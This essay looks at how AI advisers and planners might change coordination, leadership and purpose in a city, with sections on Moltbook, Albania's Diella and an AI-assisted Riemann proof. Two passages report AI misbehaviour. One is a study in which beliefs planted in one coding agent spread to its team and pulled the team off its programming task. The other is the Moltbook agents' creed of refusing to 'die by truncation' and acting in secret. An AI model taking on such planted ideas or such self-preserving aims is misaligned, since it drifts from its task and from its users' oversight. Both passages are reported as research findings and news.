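Suppose each resident now has a personal AI adviser, which knows her diary, her bad back and her opinion of the council.

One worry is that the city would lose common knowledge. Anderson's reader could see other people reading the same newspaper, but a resident can't see what her neighbour's adviser told him. Even if all the advisers recommended Saturday's clean-up, they would do it at different times and in different words, so the woman on the street wouldn't know what others had been told, just as with the letters. Opposition would also become harder. Chwe wrote that people are more likely to support an authority, "either existing or insurgent", the more others support it. Ten thousand residents could each complain about the mayor to an adviser and never learn that the others had complained too.

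The opposing argument is that advisers can do what letters can't, because they can talk to each other. Each could ask its user whether she would come to the clean-up if the other five did. Once all six had promised, the advisers could tell everyone that it was on, and *p* would be close to 100% without a party or a show of hands. The philosopher David Velleman proposed understanding shared intentions as conditional promises of this kind. Critics replied that if each person will come only if the others do, nobody has decided anything yet. The advisers would largely meet that objection by collecting the promises and turning them into a firm appointment.

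AI agents can also settle on conventions without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same letter and losing points otherwise. Agents remembered only their last five rounds, and their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents running on four language models, all now old, agreed on a single letter, most of them within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

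The groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small minority of agents that always used a different letter could also overturn an established convention once it was large enough. The choice of letter hardly matters, but if the residents' advisers settled on housing as the city's obvious priority in the same way, nobody would have chosen that priority.

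Which argument is right depends partly on trust. A resident has to believe her adviser when it reports that the other five have promised, and believe that those five trust their own advisers. So the residents still need common knowledge that the system is trustworthy, which might come from a public audit or from years of people turning up on Saturdays as promised. If the advisers earned that trust, the city could do without many of its ceremonies.

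Whether machines can coordinate people also depends on what people get by staying away. Suppose clearing the bank takes most of the street's residents but not all of them, and one resident gets 4 by staying in bed while the others work. If her adviser reports that the others are coming, she now has a reason not to go. Better information wouldn't be enough, so the city would have to appeal to her loyalty or shame, or fine her. The case for machine coordination therefore looks strong for timetables and meeting places, but much weaker for anything that requires sacrifice.

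Researchers could test this by having some groups play the 40% game after a public announcement, others with separate advisers, and others with advisers that exchange promises. They could then raise the reward for staying away and finally switch the advisers off to see who still turns up.

### The Church of Molt

In early 2026, some observers thought that AI agents had begun to invent symbols. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened at the end of January. It had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, and its agents appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism (Hyde 2026, *Prophet bots*).

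HuffPost Greece's *Κρουσταφαριανισμός* reports that the scripture described a faith for agents that refuse to die by "truncation", the loss of earlier text from a model's working memory. Its tenets included "memory is sacred". Origo's *Öntudatra ébred a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) lists customs such as a daily data refresh, weekly indexing and a silent hour for doing something useful in secret. Refresher's *Chatboti si na vlastnej sociálnej sieti založili svoje náboženstvo* reports one owner's claim that his agent built the religion while he slept and that he woke to find 43 prophets.

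Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this activity people had prompted. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any agent. Agents normally woke on a timer every few hours, so Li treated evenly spaced posts as a sign that an agent was running by itself and irregular posts as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The post that opened the Church of Molt came from an agent with irregular timing. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to log their agents in again, the religion's share of content fell from 0.51% to 0.18%.

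Timing is indirect evidence, since a person can prompt an agent on a schedule and a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly. Li uses the shutdown to validate the method, but reports in one passage that the human-run agents returned first and in another that the timer-driven ones did. The percentages are therefore rough. Even the agents that ran by themselves had human help, because they worked from personality files and the site suggested topics for their posts.

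Other researchers were more willing to credit the agents with creating religion on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes it as emerging "organically", but leaves open whether the agents shared beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training data. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) gives prompting, coordination among the agents, or both as possible explanations.

Whoever started it, Crustafarianism did very little of what a shared purpose does for people. *Agents in the Wild* counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its main community, among more than 27,000 agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents across the site barely adapted to those they interacted with and developed no lasting leaders or shared memory. There is hardly any sign that the creed changed what agents on Moltbook did, whereas the agents in the naming game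 had a convention without sharing a creed.

Beliefs designed to spread can pass from one AI agent to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas in one member of a small team of coding agents. In one trial, a devotion to whales spread through the team, which started a whale conservation project in the middle of its programming. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

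In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook for nearly five months and found that individual agents' output also grew less varied and slightly more like that of other agents. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggested that the agents that resisted this trend had owners who supplied unusual material, often from their own lives and interests, and changed it when the posts became dull. Lai and colleagues didn't randomly assign these habits to owners, so they can't be sure that the habits kept the agents interesting.

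## What leaders contribute besides expertise

Suppose a mayor has signed every budget the AI planner has written for five years and has never improved one. A councillor proposes abolishing her office and spending her salary on home visits. Whether the city would miss her depends on what she contributes besides expertise. For example, somebody has to stand up at the street party and announce Saturday's clean-up, and in most cities that would be the mayor.

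Barber (2024), in *What’s The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, lists five things a leader can do for a state. She may have skills that help people reach their goals, or end a dispute simply by choosing. Her presence in office may show respect for the way people selected her. She may embody what it means to belong to the group, and she may take the blame when things go wrong. Barber, a constitutional lawyer at Oxford, doesn't mention AI in the article. But most of his list has little to do with expertise, so an AI planner that knows more than a leader doesn't automatically replace her.

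### Choosing, and being chosen

The planner has more skill than the mayor, but making a choice doesn't always take skill. The families, the university and the pensioners rank housing, research and care so differently that whichever one the city picks, a majority would prefer another. No forecast can identify a winner, but somebody still has to pick one, and a machine or a coin toss could do that as easily as a person. Barber doubts that people often want a monarch merely to decide. When a parliament can't agree on a prime minister, they want the king to resolve the crisis well, which takes skill.

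People who lose an election can accept the result because their votes counted the same as everyone else's, and Barber writes that many people value the process for acknowledging their equality. A good forecast doesn't give them this reason to accept a decision. A pensioner who thinks the mayor is wrong about research can still accept her decision because everyone had an equal vote in electing her.

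People could also elect a machine, at least indirectly. In 2024 Steve Endacott ran for the British Parliament as "AI Steve", promising to be guided by what voters told his chatbot, and won 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions and got about 3% of the vote. Novelty candidates usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence about how people would treat an AI planner with a good record.

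Max Weber described three types of authority, each based on a different reason people believe in a regime. A hereditary king has *traditional* authority, a prophet or war hero with devoted followers has *charismatic* authority, and a tax inspector, whom people obey because of his office, has *legal* authority.

An AI system could probably acquire all three. A by-law could quickly give the planner legal authority. Tradition would take longer, but residents who have only known budgets written by the planner may eventually find it odd for a person to write one. Charisma seems the least likely. Barber compares it to the bond between relatives, which doesn't depend on how useful they are. Still, people do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back within days.

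### Taking the blame

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax office had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Ministers could take responsibility by resigning. An AI system could have written the apology and corrected the files faster than any minister, but it would have had no career to lose, and few of the families would have seen switching it off as a punishment.

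But the resignation did the ministers little harm. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, and his party came first in the election two months later. Barber describes how a leader who takes the blame can protect the state's reputation, because people can then attribute the failure to her rather than to the state. He thinks this is cruel to the leader and can help people forget faults in the whole system.

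Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The mayor would be one if the planner closed the wrong clinic and she had signed the order on page 312. Voters could vote her out, but the supplier would have no reason to fix anything, and the next mayor would sign in the same way. So the need for someone to blame is a reason to keep a human leader only if she has enough time and power to prevent some of the mistakes.

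### Saying what is going on

Linda Smircich and Gareth Morgan, two organisation researchers, argued in *Leadership: The Management of Meaning* (1982) that people lead when they succeed in defining a situation for others. In one of their cases, the president of an insurance company with a backlog of work launched "Operation June 30th", named after the date by which everyone was to catch up. He had the authority to set the deadline, but he couldn't get all the staff to see the operation as the shared challenge he intended. Many of them saw it as a way of avoiding the problems that had caused the backlog.

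A planner might well have done better than the president, because it could have read every complaint about the backlog and tried several explanations before choosing one. If defining a situation mostly means persuading people, experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a machine can already do much of it.

People care more about who is speaking when the subject is grief. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, a college at Vanderbilt University sent its students a message about looking after one another. The college disclosed at the bottom that ChatGPT had helped write it. Students had no complaint about the advice, which was ordinary and kind, but they were angry that ChatGPT had been used, and the college apologised.

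In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive than those who knew it came from AI. Within the first group, those who suspected that the person had used AI gave lower ratings.

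When a mayor speaks at a memorial, where the Dutch studies found attendance to be the bare minimum, the planner's draft may therefore be better than hers and still worth less to the families. She also can't safely read it out and hope that nobody asks who wrote it.

### Being one of the group

Social psychologists have found that people prefer leaders who seem typical of the group, meaning that they stand for what its members share and what sets them apart from others. Alex Haslam and Michael Platow (2001) had students read one of three accounts of a student leader called Chris, who had favoured colleagues who took the students' side, favoured their opponents, or treated both alike. Chris then proposed putting up permanent billboards on campus. Students supported the plan if he had favoured their side or been even-handed, but when asked for arguments in its favour, only those who had read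 that he favoured their side came up with many.

Residents of the city might likewise agree that the planner's care scheme is fair but not volunteer for it, even though they might volunteer for a mayor who grew up on their street. The experiment used a fictional student, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a city.

Barber thinks the best argument for monarchy is that the monarch can serve as an example of what it means to be a member of the state, and that people who disagree about policy can all identify with her. They can do so partly because she is vague. If she gives a speech about protecting the countryside, environmentalists can hear a call to cut pollution, farmers praise for how they manage the land, and walkers a promise of open footpaths. Nobody can force her to clarify, because she never has to vote.

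A queen who gives one speech with several possible meanings gives people something in common, even if they interpret it differently. An AI system could suit each resident more efficiently by giving him his own version of the speech, but neighbours would compare their versions, and they would no longer have a speech in common.

An exemplar doesn't have to exist. Barber mentions Alexey Stakhanov, the Soviet miner, and Lei Feng, the Chinese soldier, whose official stories were at least partly made up. A city could invent a model citizen and have the planner speak for him, but it couldn't invent someone who lives with the results. If the city chooses fifteen-minute visits over an hour's company, the mayor may receive those visits herself in thirty years, but the planner never will. Residents who care about this will notice, however well the model citizen speaks.

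### A figurehead above the machine

If the planner has the expertise and a person is better at mourning and belonging, the city could divide the job between them. The journalist Walter Bagehot described such a division in *The English Constitution* (1867). He wrote that the *dignified* parts of a constitution win people's loyalty and the *efficient* parts govern. In Britain, the queen was the main dignified part and the cabinet was the efficient one. William Dutton, founding director of the Oxford Internet Institute, points out that the United States gave both jobs to its president.

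By analogy, a human head of state could open hospitals, attend funerals and sign laws while an AI administration ran the country. This extends Bagehot's and Barber's reasoning about kings and ministers to a case neither of them discussed.

Giving ceremony and power to different people can have advantages. In Cato Unbound's *Why the Sacral Still Matters*, the historian Stephen Davies recounts George Orwell's view that fascism failed to catch on in Britain partly because the man in the gilded coach was old and powerless, while boring men in bad suits ran the country. People could cheer the figurehead and still jeer at the politicians. On this reasoning, a society would be safer if its planner were dull and people gave their affection to a mayor instead.

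But Italy was also a monarchy when Mussolini came to power, and Victor Emmanuel III remained king throughout the dictatorship. Rok Spruk, replying to other contributors in the same issue of Cato Unbound, also argued that they had reversed cause and effect, because rich and peaceful countries had fewer occasions to get rid of their kings. Surviving monarchies are therefore weaker evidence of what makes a country stable than they seem.

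Barber concludes that monarchy can't last, because sooner or later an heir will be unable to play the part, and playing it well is the only argument for keeping the office. A bad president, by contrast, still represents a democratic choice. A city could avoid this problem by electing its figurehead, as Ireland does. Barber thinks an elected prime minister has trouble forming an emotional bond with everyone, since people chose her for her policies. If a planner wrote the policies, candidates might compete on character alone, although they would then have little to promise.

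### The kings who lost their crown

The last Merovingian kings of the Franks were figureheads. By the late seventh century the leading official at court, the mayor of the palace, did most of the governing. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, described a king with long hair and a beard who sat on his throne and gave ambassadors answers that others had taught him.

Einhard was writing for the family that replaced these kings, so he had reason to make them look useless. Surviving court records show that Childebert III, who reigned until 711, ruled against the mayor's family in property disputes. But the kings' position had weakened a great deal by 737, when Theuderic IV died and the mayor, Charles Martel, governed for the rest of his life without appointing another king. His sons appointed one in 743, when they faced revolts and a king was useful to them.

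One of the sons, Carloman, gave up his office in 747 to become a monk, which left his brother Pippin the only mayor. In 751 Pippin took the crown. According to the Royal Frankish Annals, he first asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope replied that the man with the power should have the title. The annalist wrote decades later for Pippin's descendants, and some historians doubt that the exchange took place. Either way, bishops anointed Pippin as king, and the last Merovingian went to a monastery with his long hair cut off.

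### The emperors who kept theirs

Japan's emperors spent much longer in a similar position. From the late twelfth century until 1868, military rulers called shoguns did most of the governing. Davies considers Japan the best example of a ceremonial monarchy, but this simplifies the history a little, because some emperors fought for power. Emperor Go-Toba went to war against the shogunate in 1221 and lost. Go-Daigo brought down a shogunate in 1333 and ruled for about three years before another warrior drove him out. The dynasty survived both defeats, as well as poverty so severe by 1500 that Emperor Go-Kashiwabara had to wait 21 years for his enthronement ceremony.

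Frankish mayors of the palace and Japanese shoguns both had armies, and both formally held their offices from the monarchs they controlled. Pippin, one of the mayors, could become king without the old king's approval because Frankish nobles could acclaim a new king and the Church could consecrate him. Japan's emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess, which no warrior family could match and no outside authority could easily grant. A shogun who abolished the throne would also have abolished the source of his own title and given his rivals a cause. In 1868, the shogunate fell to enemies who had rallied around the emperor.

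Modern monarchs are secure for a different reason. Their governments don't need to take the crown, because elections already give those governments the right to rule and let voters dismiss them. A monarch who resists an elected government tends to lose. When Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg refused to sign a euthanasia law in 2008, parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. Occasionally a monarch's remaining authority matters a great deal. During the attempted coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal to the constitution, and nearly all of it obeyed.

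These cases don't fully apply to an AI administration, because Pippin wanted to be king and a planner may have no such ambition. But the residents could reach the pope's conclusion on their own, as the councillor who wants to abolish the office of mayor already has. The planner's supplier might agree with him. If the city wanted to protect the mayor's office, it could copy Japan and make the planner's orders void without her seal, provided nobody else could validate them.

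That would keep the mayor in office without giving her any control. The emperor's formal approval of the shogun gave his subjects no say in who held that office. Voters in modern monarchies control the government because they can replace the people who actually govern every few years. They would lack that control in a city where they could elect a figurehead mayor but never replace the planner. Juan Carlos's example also depended on officers who took his calls and did as he asked. If the planner also ran the police, the mayor would have no officers to turn to.

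### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website. According to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, it had handled 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

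Rama promised public tenders "100% free of corruption". But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that he also said he was delegating only work such as fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Speaking from a screen in parliament, Diella told critics that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to.

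Thirty-nine opposition members took the case to the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force, mainly because the court decided it couldn't review acts of that kind. In the full reasoning, published in November and described in 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*, the judges wrote that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. Responsibility for anything done with AI stays with the official who has the legal power to do it. Two dissenting judges thought a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that the government couldn't excuse the title as a matter of image.

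Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Diella's role in tenders was still uncertain a year after its announcement, and that the project was still in development. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with doubts could check it by hand.

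Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella. They suspect its director and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and both have been under house arrest. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, as summarised in 24-ore's *OCCRP*, noted that Diella's development wasn't among the suspect contracts and that no court had convicted anyone. Even so, the case weakens Rama's argument that technology has no friends, because the people who build and run it may have many.

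Albania has in effect reversed the figurehead arrangement by giving an AI system, Diella, the title of minister and a speech in parliament while humans kept the legal power. The government still relied on a person for the ceremonial part, giving Diella traditional dress and the face and voice of a popular actress, Anila Bisha. Bisha says she agreed to be the face of a website assistant, not of a minister, and is suing for €1 million. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that strangers now call her Diella in the street. A court refused to suspend the system but let her case go ahead.

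### A prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for example to ask what others had done or whether he should take the opposite view. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." His spokesman replied that Kristersson didn't share sensitive information with the services.

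Dignum's remark makes sense as a point about selection, since Swedes had given Kristersson the job of deciding, but they hadn't voted for his human advisers either. The stronger complaint is that a prime minister can learn whose side an adviser is on and sack her if she misleads him, but he knows very little about why a company's chatbot leaves something out. Nobody showed that the chatbots had changed any of Kristersson's decisions.

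### Whether people will follow an AI

Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of replacing politicians with algorithms. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, though 69% of British respondents opposed it. The question didn't describe a particular algorithm, so some of the 51% may just have been complaining about their politicians.

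People are more cautious when researchers describe an arrangement to them. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians, by an algorithm, or by the two together. People considered politicians alone the most democratic. They rated the combination just as highly as politicians on fairness of process and quality of results, and rated the algorithm alone lowest. In nine studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the outcome was good, but minded less if the machine only advised.

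The city's arrangement would therefore probably be popular, because the mayor decides and the planner advises. But these participants were judging a description, which would be the same whether the mayor studied half of the budgets or none.

Obedience is easier to observe than approval. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes while an experimenter urged them to continue. When the experimenter was a human, 12 of 14 people kept going to the end. When it was a small humanoid robot, 6 of 13 did. The groups were tiny, but nearly half of the people obeyed the robot even though it looked like a toy, and more might obey an AI that plans for a city.

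Resistance to taking orders from machines can be useful when the orders are bad. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 participants and found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The experiments did not test a human relaying an AI's instructions, as the mayor would in the city by reading out what the AI planner wrote. If people responded to her as they would to any human leader, her presence would make the planner's orders easier to carry out, whether good or bad.

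## Purpose when human effort is no longer needed

Suppose the city has bought machines that can clear the riverbank overnight, so the planner no longer needs anyone to obey it. The machines do the job better than the residents did on Saturdays. The residents can now stay home, but some of them miss going.

Their loss suggests a general argument about capable AI:

1. A person has a purpose only if some outcome depends on her effort.
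2. Capable AI will make every such outcome reachable without her effort.
3. So no purpose will remain.

The argument works only if "outcome" means the same thing in both premises. If a marathon runner wants only to be at the finish line, she could take a taxi, and the argument implies that marathon runners had no purpose even before AI existed. But if she wants to have *run* the 42 kilometres, no machine can do that for her. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to add that outcomes like this count for little or nothing, and most of the philosophical disagreement is about whether that is true.

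The word "depends" also needs care. A night nurse still has a purpose even if a colleague on call would cover her shift. But if the colleague is much better than she is, her patients would be safer if she went home. Someone who insists on doing a job that a machine does better may also be leaving the people they serve worse off.

AI would have to be plentiful as well as capable. An architect who types faster than her assistant still employs him so that she can spend her time designing. Similarly, if the city has only enough machines for half of its home visits, the residents' visits still matter, even if the machines' are better. So the second premise is partly a prediction about cost and supply, and in 2026 it is false for most of what people do in a day.

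### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which everything goes well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that this goes further than the end of paid work, which Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy". A woman who no longer needs a job can still exercise to stay fit or study to learn Spanish. Under "deep redundancy", she would need to do neither, because tiny machines would keep her fit while she slept and a change to her brain would let her speak Spanish.

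Bostrom offers five defences against the charge that such a life would be empty. An example of each from the city makes them easier to compare.

| Defence | Example | Does anyone have to set a goal for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | A resident feels wonderful most of the time | No |
| Texture of experience | Her pleasure comes from following a piece of music closely | No |
| Activity for its own sake | She walks by the river because she likes walking | No |
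| Artificial purpose | She tries to swim the length of the river | Only if the purpose is shared |
| Sociocultural entanglement | She tends her mother's grave because she promised to | No, but others may have to keep the custom going |

A purpose is artificial when someone adopts it in order to have a purpose, as when a swimmer sets herself a task because she wants something to strive for. It is natural when the person would have reason to pursue it anyway. A daughter who has promised to tend a grave already has a reason to visit it, and although a machine could weed it more neatly, it couldn't keep her promise. Bostrom thinks that traditions, promises and people's wishes about who does what could supply natural purposes even in a world that no longer needs human effort.

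Japan's Ise shrine shows how much work this kind of purpose can support. Its priests and carpenters have rebuilt the main sanctuaries about every twenty years since the seventh century, except for a gap of more than a hundred years during the civil wars. Nobody adopted the custom to create work for carpenters. A sturdier building wouldn't need replacing so often, but the priests and carpenters think it wouldn't honour the goddess properly.

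A shared artificial purpose needs more organisation than an individual one. If two streets want to race each other to clear their banks by hand, somebody has to choose the day, forbid machines and decide what happens to a household that uses one anyway. The council could do this, or a club that anyone may leave. Bostrom's other defences mostly don't need such a body, so even if he is right that life would be good, a population wouldn't necessarily need common goals.

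Hammerton describes a serious objection from another philosopher, Thaddeus Metz. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces some value, and nobody could produce value if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that a person could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more chance to do so in utopia than now. That is plausible for a man who spends his life listening to Bach, but less so for the nurse, who wanted her patients to get better because of what she did.

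Hammerton finds Bostrom's reply incomplete. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how to weigh them against meaning. He also offers a theory of meaning that a utopian life could satisfy, but he doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories. So a reader who already agrees with Metz has little reason to change her mind.

### Whether a game is enough

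Bernard Suits worked through a similar problem in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's goal can be described without mentioning golf: to get a small ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The golfer accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

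Suits then imagined a utopia where machines supply everything people want, and concluded that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. He describes two utopians who are playing games even if they call it something else. One wants to build houses, although houses are available on request. The other wants to do scientific research, although the computers already hold all the answers. Suits compares the researcher to a man who solves a crossword without looking up the solution.

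Suits wasn't entirely comfortable with the idea of a life of nothing but games. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than the machines' houses, and that somebody needs to solve the old scientific problems again.

Susan Wolf's account helps explain their unease. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argued that a life is meaningful when a person actively engages with things that she loves and that are worth loving. Enjoyment isn't enough, and Wolf gives the example of a person who is blissfully fulfilled by doing crosswords all day. On this view, the utopian researcher's life would have meaning only if his subject were worth the attention. Physics seems more likely to be worth it than a crossword, even when somebody else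 already has the answer. Few people would say that a teenager wastes her afternoon by working through a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, even though it was first proved two and a half thousand years ago.

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, defended a world of games more wholeheartedly in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most people would be better off without paid work, but worries that automation elsewhere in life will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, leaving them as recipients of benefits. He considers a future in which people merge with machines to keep up, but prefers one in which they pursue games and other activities whose outcomes matter little beyond the activity itself. Through these activities, people could develop skill and character and belong to communities with their own standards.

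Danaher's answer preserves agency within games. A woman who captains her street's rowing team makes real decisions, and her crew may admire her courage, but she still has no part in deciding whether the city builds a research park. The answer therefore works better as a response to losing a job than to losing a say in public decisions.

### What the mill supplied

In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how people lived without work in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed in 1929 and 1930. About three quarters of the village's families had nobody in regular work. The villagers had more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. The researchers timed people crossing the village and found that the men walked slowly and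 kept stopping. They also asked the men to write down how they had spent the day, and many could account for very little of it. The women still had households to run and stayed much busier.

Jahoda later listed what a job provides besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, gives them status, keeps them active, and involves them in a shared purpose.

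But the villagers were also very poor. The researchers sorted families by mood, and the groups in worse spirits had less money. Monthly income per adult was 34 schillings among the families they called unbroken, 30 among the resigned, 25 among the despairing and 19 among the apathetic. The villagers may have needed food and money more than they needed a purpose. We can't learn from Marienthal how a rich population would behave if its mills closed and everyone's income went up.

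An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to separating the effects of work from those of pay. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees, giving some of them simple paid survey work, others about the same amount of money without work, and a third group neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being considerably more than the money alone did. About two thirds of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay. The refugees had little else to do in the camp, so the result probably overstates the benefit of work for people with hobbies and friends. It also doesn't show that the benefit requires a job, since an unpaid activity such as singing in a choir can also provide a regular schedule and people who notice when someone is missing.

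### Chess and Go after the machines

People still play chess, even though computers have been better at it since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a television series attracted many new players, but computers don't seem to have ended interest in the game.

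Go players have also improved. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little for decades, then rose after AI systems surpassed people in about 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more often good.

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, did lose heart. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat him four games to one in 2016, and he retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Still, Lee had spent his life trying to be the best at Go, and AlphaGo could take away that purpose in a way it couldn't for someone who plays to beat a relative.

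Chess clubs and websites also have to ban computer help and catch cheats, which is the sort of work a shared artificial purpose needs. Chess was always a game, so its players had less to lose than people whose work has been useful to others. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks his field may have just had its "Move 37", a reference to a move by AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players. Mathematics is a harder test than chess because mathematicians thought they were finding things out for everyone.

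### Mathematicians and the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

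The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to certify it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, which passed its checks the next day.

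Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The proof involved human effort. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. One step of that argument doesn't work for whole numbers, and he says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he found a substitute for it. Claude then supplied crucial parts that Alpöge said he didn't yet fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

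Even so, many mathematicians already felt that nobody needed them. After OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days later by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company. He warned an audience of about 150 that their profession might not exist when they graduated, and they responded with anger. As in Marienthal, it is hard to tell the loss of purpose from the loss of a livelihood, since a student who fears she will never get a job has reason to be upset whatever she thinks mathematics is for.

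In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao (2026) argues that solving problems was never the only goal of mathematics. Mathematicians also want to understand the world, train students and build theories others can use. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could count solved problems and assume the rest would follow. AI can produce solutions without advancing the other goals. Tao thinks a result should be published only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he would treat a proof no human can explain as incomplete, even if software has verified it.

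By that standard, mathematicians still have work to do on the Riemann Hypothesis. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who helped bring Lean into mainstream mathematics, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

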